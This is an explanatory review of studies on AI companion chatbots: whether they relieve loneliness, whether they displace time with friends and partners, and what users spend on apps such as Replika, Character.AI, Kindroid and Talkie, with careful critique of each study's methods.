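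People who spoke to ChatGPT ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but only in an analysis that compared people with equal daily use. Voice led people to use ChatGPT for longer, about six minutes a day with the expressive voice compared with just over four minutes of typing. Matching people at six minutes therefore compares unusually keen users of text with typical users of voice, which undoes some of the benefit of randomising.

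People who discussed personal topics ended the trial slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, which fits the slightly worse emotional health in Kirk and colleagues' British trial. But they were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations raised reliance by almost 9 points on a 100-point scale.

The two trials measured reliance differently and compared personal talk with different things. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people wished they could bring their problems to the AI between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. Someone who has spent a month debating policy with it has little reason to say yes to many of these questions. Fang and colleagues asked whether people needed the chatbot and felt distress at being apart from it. Their comparison group could also talk about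 personal matters, and people who choose their own topics may come to value the chatbot more than people who must answer a set prompt, such as what they are most grateful for.

### Relief after fifteen minutes

The best evidence that companions help lonely people comes from experiments that measured loneliness just before and after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot they believed was a person.

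On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 34 to 27 after talking to the chatbot and from 38 to 31 after talking to the stranger. Watching YouTube made no clear difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. Only 54 people in the analysis had talked to the chatbot and 46 to the stranger, so the experiment could have missed a substantial difference between the two. The researchers had also excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the study, but the results held when those people were included.

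A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested why companions help. Everyone talked to GPT-4 for 15 minutes, but the model's instructions differed between groups. A caring companion called Jessie reduced loneliness by about 9 points and an unemotional assistant by 2. A bot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversions made no difference. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with Jessie and 25 with the assistant, and De Freitas and colleagues think feeling heard explains most of the benefit. Participants could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, though, because they answered the same questions about loneliness before and after talking to a friendly chatbot.

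De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long version. One group talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day, and a control group only reported their loneliness. Among the 676 people who completed all seven days, loneliness fell by about 6 points over each daily conversation, and the companion group was less lonely overall after chatting than the control group. But the control group also became less lonely over the week, perhaps because being asked each day how they felt seemed caring. In his later review, De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable, because it did not build up from one session to the next.

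Like a painkiller, a companion may be useful even if the relief it gives lasts only a few hours. But someone who needs that relief again every evening has a reason to keep returning, so people can continue to rely on a companion even though its effect is temporary.

### A chatbot or a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether the relief builds up over two weeks, in a trial that the university describes in *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. Each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, texted a chatbot called Sam or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listened, sympathised and checked in.

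Loneliness fell only among the students who texted another person, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing an entry.

Sam did worse than the human partners despite expressing more empathy. But students showed more empathy to each other than to Sam, and Li suggests that they may have missed the chance to give something back. If she is right, people need to give care as well as receive it, and a companion that appears needy might relieve loneliness better than Sam did. It might also capture more of the user's care, which is what De Freitas fears. This trial can't test either possibility because Sam was not designed to need anything.

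The result also has simpler explanations. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the student pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, and a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party. The trial therefore compared a chatbot with someone who might become a friend, so it is not surprising that texting the student helped more.

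Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting to Replika, a commercial companion, or playing word games such as Wordle, which have no social content. They checked timestamped screenshots to make sure people did it. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

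After one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support and for company than the comparison group did, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Under the satiation theory, in which time with a machine uses up the appetite for people, their wish should have been weaker. But the difference had gone by the end of the third week and the study was small, so this is only weak evidence against the theory.

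Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's study, 22% of the people assigned to Replika had continued to use it at all, while 62% of those assigned to word games had continued to play. Kirk and colleagues found that warm AI increased people's stated interest in future companionship, but they did not track whether anyone acted on it. The low continued use of Replika is a reason for caution about such intentions.

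### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 15 minutes | Stranger, YouTube, doing nothing | Fell after the chatbot and after the stranger |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily sessions | 7 days | Daily survey only | Lower just after chatting |
| UBC | 14 days | Fellow student, journal | Fell only with the student |
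| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Word games | No difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Other versions of ChatGPT | Small differences by voice and topic |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder AI | No difference in a combined social health score |

Much of the disagreement comes from when each team asked about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt as soon as the conversation ended. The longer trials asked about life in general, with statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and a pleasant 15-minute conversation is unlikely to change people's answers to those. A companion can easily make someone feel better right after a conversation without making them any less lonely by the end of the month. Two of the longer trials fit this pattern. Sam improved students' moods but not their loneliness, and warm AI improved moods in the British trial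 but not average emotional or social health.

The comparison group matters almost as much. Companions look best when compared with doing nothing or filling in a survey. In the six-week wellness chatbot study that De Freitas cites, students with the chatbot also became less lonely than students who received no intervention. The advantage disappears when the comparison group keeps a journal or plays word games. A daily routine, a sense of taking part in something and regular attention from researchers may all help a little, and a group that does nothing lacks some of these.

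Forgetfulness is another possible explanation for Sam's poor results, but it is unlikely to be the main one. De Freitas suggests that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations, whereas his own team's week-long companion did. But when Kirk and colleagues randomised whether the chatbot had memory, participants clearly noticed the difference, and it had no effect on their emotional or social health.

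It is harder to tell how much depends on the user. The students in the Canadian trial were not very lonely to begin with and had plenty of potential friends nearby. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Researchers who assign companions to ordinary volunteers learn little about someone like Ayrin, who designed her own chatbot boyfriend and used it for 20 hours a week.

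Feeling heard may also differ from feeling known. Jessie's users felt heard after 15 minutes, but the psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person, and so does not create a meaningful connection. That would explain why relief fades, and it fits the British participants, who felt less understood by their AI as they got to know it. None of these trials tested Epley's explanation directly.

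### Did anyone see less of other people?

Most of these trials were not designed to measure displacement. The loneliness experiments by De Freitas and colleagues focused on feelings, not on how people spent the rest of their day. Guingrich and Graziano asked how satisfied people were with their relationships. Kirk and colleagues asked about family and friends, but combined the answers with those about loneliness into one score. Fang and colleagues analysed contact with other people separately, but relied on questionnaires and had no comparison group without AI.

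Participants also spent little time talking with the companions. Five to ten minutes every weekday comes to 25 to 50 minutes a week, and Fang and colleagues' participants averaged about 37 minutes. Even if all of that time had come from time with friends, a questionnaire might not have detected the change. People who use AI socially by choice report an average of about five and a half hours a week. The trials were also short compared with people's relationships with companions. The year-long evidence comes from *Living with AI Companions*, a survey of Character.AI users that did not randomise anyone.

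Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial with a more natural comparison. Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to use chatbots for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them, and came to enjoy spending time with people more. This does not look like displacement, although enjoying time with people more does not necessarily mean spending more time with them.

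A November 2026 trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took AI away from people who already used it. For two weeks, 306 people gave up AI, while another 319 gave it up for only one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely and interacted more with other people. The effect on loneliness was modest, and if stopping had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

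This trial comes closest to observing Dana's week with and without her companion, because it changed people's real habits instead of adding a few minutes of assigned chat. But it removed every kind of AI, and participants used AI for work and entertainment as well as for company. Someone who can't ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet may ask a colleague, which counts as social interaction even if they never used AI for company. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, and some may have made a point of seeing friends. A clearer test of displacement would take only the companion away from people who already have one and record whom they spend the time with instead.

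## Surveys of whether companions take time from other people

Surveys can follow people who chose their own companions and have used them for months or years, which the trials could not do. But surveys don't assign companions at random, so if a man chats to one every night and rarely sees anyone, he may have neglected his friends because of it, or he may have downloaded it because he had already lost touch with them.

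*Living with AI Companions* tests displacement more directly than the other surveys. A team led from Stanford University surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how freely they confided in them. Only the second included a question about how much time a day people had spent with others in person over the past week, with six possible answers from less than 10 minutes to more than three hours.

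A high intensity score reflects attachment as well as use. Only one of the seven questions behind the score is about time. Others cover whether chatbots are part of someone's daily routine, how many chatbots they could discuss private matters with, and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared.

By the second survey, about a quarter of the people who took part again had stopped using chatbots. Those who had used them most intensively at the start were the most likely to have continued. A year later, they also confided in chatbots more than other users did and used them more for companionship, even after accounting for how much they had done so at the start.

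In the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The pattern was similar for people who confided in chatbots or used them for companionship. The researchers measured well-being by averaging six answers on a seven-point scale about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, belonging and support from others. They see the results as consistent with companions displacing human contact and so lowering well-being.

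### How large the effect is

The size of this effect depends on two estimates. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity reported 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. And for each standard deviation of extra time with people, well-being was 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying them gives the part of the link between chatbots and well-being that runs through time with people:

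−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024

For one person, that effect is tiny. A standard deviation of the well-being score is about 1.4 points, and an unusually intensive user would score about 0.03 points lower on the seven-point scale, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. Marking one of the six answers a point lower would lower the score by 0.17 points, so the estimated effect is about what would result if only one in five intensive users did that.

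The difference in time is easier to notice. If time with people varies about as much as time with chatbots did on the same six-step scale, 0.17 standard deviations is roughly a quarter of a step. In the middle of the scale, where a step is 45 minutes to an hour, that is 10 to 15 minutes a day, or around an hour and a half a week. The conversion is rough, but it shows how a change too small to affect someone's happiness much could still matter to the people they see less of.

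In the researchers' figures, lower in-person contact explains only about a quarter of the link between more intense use and lower well-being, although they say the link is "mainly" due to it. The link was −0.08 before they accounted for time with people and −0.06 afterwards. The remaining link was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the remaining link was −0.11 and significant.

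### Whether the companion is the cause

The Stanford-led team can't show that anyone's time with people fell, because it has no figure for that time from the first survey. A user who spent an hour a day with others at the second survey may have spent three hours a day with people before he found Character.AI, or only 20 minutes.

The researchers adjusted for how people felt a year earlier when they estimated the link between human contact and later well-being. This solves part of the problem, since people who were unhappy all along no longer count as evidence that a lack of contact made them unhappy. But the researchers did not directly make the same adjustment when they estimated the link between chatbots and contact. Someone who was already depressed might avoid people and chat more, which would produce the −0.17 even if chatbots displaced no human contact. Even with the adjustment, a person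 who became depressed during the year might stay at home because of it.

The researchers also checked whether the results depended on measuring chatbot use and well-being at the same time. They simulated each person's use between the surveys by blending the two real measurements and adding random noise. More use was always linked to lower well-being, but the link weakened as they gave more weight to the first measurement. This could mean that only recent use matters, or that people chat more when they feel bad. The simulation can't show what happened between the surveys, such as a divorce.

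Another weakness is that about 63% of the original sample did not return, mostly because they had left Prolific, the recruitment site, and the team could no longer contact them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use, and were more likely to be single. The follow-up therefore lost many of the heaviest users, whom displacement should affect most.

To reduce the resulting bias, the team used a Heckman correction. They used each person's answers to the first survey and number of completed Prolific tasks to estimate the chance that the person would return. They then added to their models a term based on that chance, so that returning participants who resembled the dropouts could partly represent them. The term mattered because the returning participants who most resembled the dropouts spent more time with other people, which suggests that the missing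 users were probably more sociable than those who stayed.

A Heckman correction can't account for what nobody measured. If someone found a sociable new job, stopped doing paid surveys and lost interest in her companion, she would be missing for reasons closely tied to the question. The correction works best with a factor that affects who returns but is unrelated to the outcome. The number of tasks completed on Prolific may not qualify, because people who do thousands of online tasks may see fewer people.

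### Loneliness before and after

If lonely people turn to companions, a single survey will make companions look harmful even if they have no effect. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) used four surveys over a year to see whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Dunn was also the senior author of the trial in which texting a fellow student reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 adults from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia took part and 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, which could mean asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking company.

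People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People whose social use of chatbots rose also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events, including breakups and moving home, so those are less likely to explain the result. Isolation and chatbot use could reinforce each other.

But this result depends on a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected still later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not clearly predict a later loss of connection. The broader measure is more stable, so it might miss a gradual change. The effect on isolation might instead be due to chance, since the analysis was exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution. Neither measure counts hours spent with friends, and someone can feel more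 isolated while seeing the same people.

A Japanese study gives another reason to distrust one-time surveys. In *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, researchers followed 3,533 adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT in more social ways, such as asking for advice, were lonelier and had lower well-being. But over the six months, this use did not predict lower well-being through greater loneliness.

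The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore firmer than the evidence for the reverse, since Folk and Dunn found it with both of their measures. Children's reports fit this too. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who rarely or never used AI. Those figures cover AI of every kind, including search summaries, and the report acknowledges that loneliness could be either a cause or a result of AI use. But among children who found it harder to make friends, 48% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who found it easy. Trouble making friends seems more likely to be the reason for confiding in a chatbot than the result of it.

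### Teenagers and serious conversations

An earlier survey for the same organisation, an American non-profit that studies children's use of media, asked directly about substitution. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI companions. It found that 72% had used one at least once and 13% used one every day. The definition included ChatGPT when teenagers used it as a companion, and Robb told Education Week (2025) that confusion over what counted may have inflated the numbers a little.

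The survey's best-known finding is that a third of the 758 teenagers who had used an AI companion, or about 24% of everyone surveyed, had at some point taken a serious matter to one rather than to a person. Half of that third had done so only once or twice. About 4% of users, or 3% of all the teenagers, said they did it frequently.

This is at least a direct report of a conversation held with a machine instead of a person, but it doesn't show that the conversation would otherwise have been with a person. Twelve percent of users said they could tell a companion things they would not tell friends or family. A teenager who would otherwise have told nobody has not taken anything from a parent, and she may later tell a parent after trying it out on the chatbot. The survey can't distinguish her from someone who used to confide in her mother and has stopped.

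Robb and Mann also found that 80% of users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6% spent more time with the AI. This is good evidence that few teenagers spend most of their social time with chatbots, but weak evidence that chatbots don't take time from friends. A boy who used to spend 20 hours a week with friends, and now spends 15 with them and five with a chatbot, would truthfully say that he spends much more time with his friends than with the chatbot, even though he has lost five hours a week with them.

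Robb and Mann also report that 67% of teenagers said conversations with AI companions were less satisfying than conversations with friends, while 10% said they were more satisfying. They asked everyone, including the 28% who had never used a companion, so some answers are guesses. The share of users who find these conversations more satisfying could be higher or lower than 10%.

### Coaches and romantic partners

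The harm a companion does to other relationships may depend on the role it plays. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. They identified ten roles that companions play, including soulmate, philosopher, coach and guardian, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction in what users wrote. They did not find that romantic companions do the most damage, even though these compete with human partners.

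These signs are adapted from a framework by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. They are thoughts dominated by the companion, using it to manage moods, growing attachment, anxiety after stopping, failed attempts to quit, and disruption to life, including damage to offline relationships. Companions in the role of romantic partner were linked mostly to managing moods (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to life was more common with those in the role of coach (25%) or guardian (19%).

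The companions that users said caused them the most trouble offline were often the practical ones. This could again be a selection effect, because people whose relationships and plans are already going badly have good reason to want a coach. But practical companions could also give people less reason to contact each other, since someone who gets all her advice from a chatbot no longer needs to call her brother for it.

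*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, the trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI, offers some support for this. Although 84% of participants used AI mainly for productivity, those who went without it for two weeks saw others in person more often than those who gave it up for a day, by 0.18 standard deviations. In about 8% of their written answers, they described turning to other people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes.

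After people gave up AI, their loneliness fell by about the same amount whether they had been light or heavy daily users, though it fell further among those who had had ChatGPT accounts for longer. If AI simply took hours away from friends, the heaviest daily users should have gained most from giving it up. The result suggests that AI may displace reasons to talk to people as much as the time to do so. A companion that gives good advice could remove a reason to talk to a friend even if its user spends only ten minutes a day with it.

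The Reddit study doesn't measure how common any of this is. Agarwal and colleagues counted posts rather than people, and inferred signs of addiction from the text without diagnosing anyone. More than 60% of the posts came from a single forum about Replika. They took only posts with many upvotes from the Character.AI forum, by far the largest community, and readers may be more likely to upvote dramatic stories. People who use a companion without much trouble also have less reason to post.

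### What app logs record

Most of these figures rely on people's memory. In the deactivation trial, people who had gone two weeks without AI said two weeks later that they were still using it much less than the one-day group. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, about half of the total, the two groups did not clearly differ in time, messages or sessions. With only half of the participants included, this comparison could have missed a real difference, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people to estimate their own use.

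Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, measured use with data from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices. Young people who used generative AI apps spent an average of 2.4 minutes a day on them, and the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. The heaviest users spent more than 40 minutes a day, and Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) gives the maximum as 172.5 minutes.

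The typical child in those logs spent 11 seconds a day, or about a minute a week, so it is close to impossible that this use displaced time with friends. The heaviest users spent 40 minutes a day, which could displace such time because it adds up to nearly five hours a week, close to the average reported by adults who use AI socially.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) examined what children used AI apps for by analysing what 3,363 young Aura users typed into them over nine months. A language model, checked against human judgements, labelled everything a child typed into one app on one day, and a day could have several labels. On 62% of these days, children used the AI as a tool, such as for homework. Sexual role-play appeared on 15%, romantic role-play on 8% and friend-like conversation on 6%. Children typed more on days with romantic or sexual role-play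 or emotional support than on days when they used AI as a tool, so companion-like uses take up more of their attention than the number of days suggests.

These records also have gaps. The keyboard study left out chatbots inside apps with another main purpose, such as Snapchat, and covered only children whose parents had installed monitoring software. More importantly, neither study measured time with people. Researchers have already used smartphone keystrokes to study how young people communicate, so they could also check whether a child writes to friends less in the weeks when she writes to a chatbot more. Keystrokes would not show whether she sees her friends less in person.

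### Evidence of more contact with people

Some users say companions help them interact with other people. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of teenage users (45% of girls and 34% of boys) said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion. They most often mentioned starting conversations, followed by giving advice and expressing emotions.

This evidence is about as direct as the evidence that a third of users chose AI over a person, and it deserves the same scrutiny. Teenagers can report that they used a skill, but they can't know whether they would have managed without practising. Robb and Mann also didn't ask whether the practice led to more time with anyone. And 60% said they don't use companions to practise social skills, which limits how many could benefit.

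In the 2026 survey, 47% of children who had a harder time making friends had used AI to practise conversations or social skills, compared with 37% of those who found it easy. This suggests that practice appeals more to children who need it. If the practice works, companions could be making these children less lonely, even though AI use looks harmful in a survey taken at a single point in time because lonelier children use it more.

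Adults' accounts are mixed. In 42% of their answers, the people who had given up AI for two weeks described an improvement in their social lives, and in another 42% they described little or no change. In about 9% they described worse or mixed interactions, so losing AI may have made social life harder for a few of them. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* describes a study of lonely students in which feeling friendship with the chatbot did not predict how much they interacted with it. The students seemed to use it to cope rather than as a friend, which would leave room for real friends, but the study surveyed them only once.

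Even the Character.AI survey may include people whose companions bring them closer to others. Its definition of companionship covers using chatbots to strengthen social interactions with other people as well as for company. Someone who asks a character how to make up with her sister could fall into the same category as someone who talks to the character because she has stopped speaking to her sister. People in this category spent less time with others on average, but that could be true even if contact rose for a substantial minority. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know why companions add to some people's relationships and compete with others'.

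### Partners and families

*Living with AI Companions* argues that when a companion takes time from people, the user gets something in return but the partner, child or friend does not. The paper draws on Robert Putnam, whose work on the decline of community life Bryson also used. It argues that if enough people turn from one another to AI, those around them lose company and support, and may have less reason to keep up their own social lives. The researchers did not measure these effects.

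At the start, 59% of the Character.AI users, or about 700 people, were in a romantic relationship, so their partners could be affected. Only the users were surveyed, and their in-person time was measured for everyone combined, including family, friends, classmates and coworkers. If an intensive user does spend an hour and a half less with people each week, the data can't show how much of that time her partner loses.

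Well-being scores can't settle how much this matters, because they measure only the user's well-being. Applying Bryson's test would mean also asking the husband, who might be spending every evening alone or might be glad that his wife has someone to talk to about her work. Asking her won't reveal which is true. The Reddit evidence on damaged relationships has the same limitation, because users who haven't noticed the damage don't post about it.

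## What people spend on companion apps

Payments leave better records than conversations do, because every purchase passes through an app store or a bank. But the companies that hold those records mostly publish totals and averages, if they publish anything. Prices are easy to find and revenue can be estimated, but it is much harder to find out who pays and what they would otherwise have done with the money.

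### What costs money

Most companion apps let people chat for free and charge for a longer, richer or more intimate version of the same relationship. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) listed Replika's prices as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could choose whether the chatbot was their friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and could talk to it by voice or in virtual reality. Users could separately buy changes to its appearance, personality and knowledge.

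These prices strongly favoured commitment. Twelve monthly payments came to about $240, more than three times the annual price. The lifetime plan took just over four years to become cheaper than paying annually, so buyers saved money only if their attachment and the company both lasted that long.

| App | Date of prices | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 2024 paper | $19.99 | $69.96 |
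| Replika | March 2026 | $7.99 or $14.99 | $49.99 or $69.99 |
| Character.AI | June 2026 | $9.99 | $94.99 |
| Kindroid | July 2026 | $15.99 | $159.99 |

The newer Replika prices come from App Pricing Lab's *Replika*, a page that tracks the American App Store and lists two prices for each period without explaining the difference. Prices for Kindroid, a smaller rival, come from the same site's *Kindroid*. The Character.AI prices come from *Character AI pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog. Adi reports that Character.AI shows free users ads in the middle of chats and limits their voice calls, while subscribers get unlimited calls and a newer model.

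Companion apps sell extras and higher-priced plans on top of their basic subscriptions. Replika sells packs of "gems", its in-app currency, for up to $19.99. Its page on Apple's Canadian App Store also lists an annual Ultra plan at 114.99 Canadian dollars and a Platinum plan at 123.99. Replika advertises Ultra as offering deeper "emotional connection", and the plan lets users save memories and see which ones the chatbot uses. Kindroid charges extra for audio, additional characters and "selfies", or generated pictures of the companion. It also sells Ultra and MAX subscriptions at $28.99 and $68.99.

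Developers of smaller apps have been frank about how they choose what to charge for. Noé Campo, who runs Seewa AI alone, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible" (*Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy*, 2026). He allows ten free messages a day and charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month for more. Users can design a companion's body for free, but are asked to pay when they click "create". If someone stops replying for several days, Campo's system emails them a message based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

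Dennis Colley's HereHaven gives everyone unlimited messages and charges for longer replies, more personas and several simultaneous chats with the same character. Campo's limit applies on the first day, before most users can have become attached, whereas Colley lets a relationship develop before he asks for money. If attachment makes people spend more, Colley should earn more from each user who stays, but neither developer has published the figures needed to test this.

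### How much the apps earn

The most widely repeated revenue figures come from Appfigures, a company that sells estimates of app downloads and sales. Business Ghana's *AI companion apps on track* reports Appfigures' estimate that people had spent $221 million on companion apps by July 2025, across 220 million downloads, or about a dollar per download. Appetizer Mobile (2025) reports the company's estimate of $82 million for the first half of 2025, and a forecast of more than $120 million for the whole year. The forecast looks low, since spending at the same pace for another six months would have brought the total to $164 million.

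The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, estimated that the UK's companion sector earned about £1.3 billion (roughly $1.7 billion) in 2024, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. That is more than seven times Appfigures' estimate of what people worldwide had ever spent on companion apps in the two main app stores.

Appfigures' total leaves out payments on websites, which could explain part of the gap. But a linked analysis of 110 companion sites put British visits at between 46 and 91 million a month. If all £1.3 billion came from those visits, the sites would have earned about £1.20 to £2.40 per visit. The investment firm ARK Invest, by contrast, estimated that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions. The £1.3 billion may include foreign customers or a much wider range of products. Until someone reconciles the two figures,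 the app-store estimate is the safer guide to what ordinary users pay for companion apps on their phones.

The market is growing quickly on any of these measures. DigitalToday reports that Sensor Tower, a competitor of Appfigures, found that companion apps' revenue from in-app purchases rose about 30% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Both firms sell data to people who build or invest in apps, so they have some interest in making the market look active. The consultancy Grand View Research forecasts that the market will reach $141 billion by 2030, a figure that calls for even more caution.

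The app-store estimates for companion apps exclude the $200 a month that Ayrin paid for ChatGPT. Appfigures' *ChatGPT Crosses $3 Billion in Mobile Revenue, Cementing AI's Paid Future* estimates that ChatGPT's app took $338 million in December 2025, more than companion apps had taken in total by that July. Most of the emotional users in Kirk and colleagues' survey named general-purpose products, so much of the money people spend on AI relationships may go to ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions. This spending is hard to separate out because someone like Ayrin uses the same subscription for romance and exam revision.

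### Who pays, and how much

The best figures on paying users come from a draft stock-market prospectus by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that owns the companion app Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye. A company seeking investors wants to show growth, but these figures come from its own accounts rather than an outsider's estimate.

Probably fewer than 3% of the people who used the two apps in the first nine months of 2025 paid for them. Over that period, 1.39 million users paid at least once, and the apps gained 51 million new users. Dividing the number of payers by the apps' average of 20 million monthly active users gives 7%, but that compares nine months of payers with a single month of users. Campo's app is tiny, but its figures look similar. Its monthly revenue of about $100 would require between four and eight subscribers, out of nearly 400 users.

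Those who paid for Talkie or Xingye spent only about $5 each on average over the nine months. Advertising brought in $11.2 million, or 60% of the total, compared with $6.6 million from subscriptions and $1.0 million from one-off purchases. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025), by contrast, describes advertising as something that companion apps have yet to rely on. Users who never pay can still bring in revenue for MiniMax, because each extra hour they spend in the app is another chance to show them an advertisement.

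An average of $5 could include a few people who spent far more. If 1% of the payers, about 13,900 people, had spent $200 each, they would account for more than a third of the money from subscriptions and purchases, and everyone else would have spent about $3.50 on average. The accounts are equally consistent with nearly everybody spending $5. MiniMax did not publish the breakdown needed to distinguish between these possibilities, and it has since disclosed less. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that revenue from consumer products doubled to $42.6 million, partly because users were more willing to pay, but the total combines Talkie with products such as a video generator.

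Appfigures found that the top 10% of companion apps earn 89% of the revenue, but this figure doesn't show how spending differs between customers.

The strongest hint of heavy spending comes from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors. It estimates that Crack and Kyarapu, two character-chat apps from the Korean company Wrtn, were making more than $8 million a month by April 2026 from fewer than 500,000 monthly users. That is over $16 a month per user, including those who pay nothing. Talkie and Xingye made about ten cents per user a month, including advertising revenue. If one in ten of Wrtn's users paid, the average payer would be spending more than $160 a month. However, Wrtn's apps centre on interactive stories, and people may be paying for the next chapter without being attached to any character.

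### One person's year

Dana, the invented user who spends five hours a week with a companion, would pay Kindroid $191.88 a year at the monthly rate. Suppose she also buys a pack of 100 selfie credits for $11.49 and a pack of audio credits for $14.99 every month:

12 × ($15.99 + $11.49 + $14.99) = $509.64

If a dog's food costs $40 a month, that is $480 a year, not counting vet bills. Dana's companion costs slightly more than that with the extras. Without them, it costs less than ChatGPT's standard paid plan, which is $240 a year. She gets about 260 hours of conversation a year, at 74 cents an hour without the extras or almost $2 with them.

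Ayrin's plan would have cost $2,400 for a full year, but most Talkie users pay nothing. Robot pet owners have to buy the robot and may later have to pay for repairs.

### Does attachment make people spend more?

Muldoon and Parke argue that companies deliberately deepen users' attachment to sell them more, which they call an "emotional upselling loop". One example is an unrequested voice message that the user must pay to hear, sent with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice message for the first time". Their article is theoretical and has no data on how many people pay to listen or whether more attached users pay more often.

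Two reviews of Replika on the Apple App Store suggest what some subscribers value, though people who write reviews may not be typical. One reviewer had started paying because the app had become so good, and praised the customisable avatar and the depth of the conversations, but complained that the feeling of connection vanished whenever the companion forgot something they had just discussed. Another, who had bought the app four years earlier, resented updates that made the companion agree with everything and added a feature with limited points, yet still called the app completely worth the money. Both seem to have been paying for a particular relationship and to have judged the product by whether it kept that relationship going.

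A third reviewer was too busy to say hello every day and wanted a second AI to keep the first one company, because the first had said it was bored and lonely. De Freitas's theory describes this sort of care, and a company could easily charge for it. Kindroid already sells an extra character slot for $3.49, though buyers may just want someone else to talk to.

Attachment may not lead to high spending. MiniMax's accounts show that people who paid for its video generator, Hailuo AI, spent $56 on average over the same nine months, about ten times as much as those who paid for its companion apps, Talkie or Xingye. The comparison is rough because making videos probably costs more than making text, but plenty of people pay for software they feel nothing for. The number of people paying for the companion apps nearly tripled in a year, while their average spending fell from $7 to $5.

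A survey showing that subscribers feel closer to their companions than other users do would not prove that attachment leads people to subscribe. Subscribing buys better memory and voice calls, which could strengthen attachment, and people may talk themselves into valuing something because they have paid for it.

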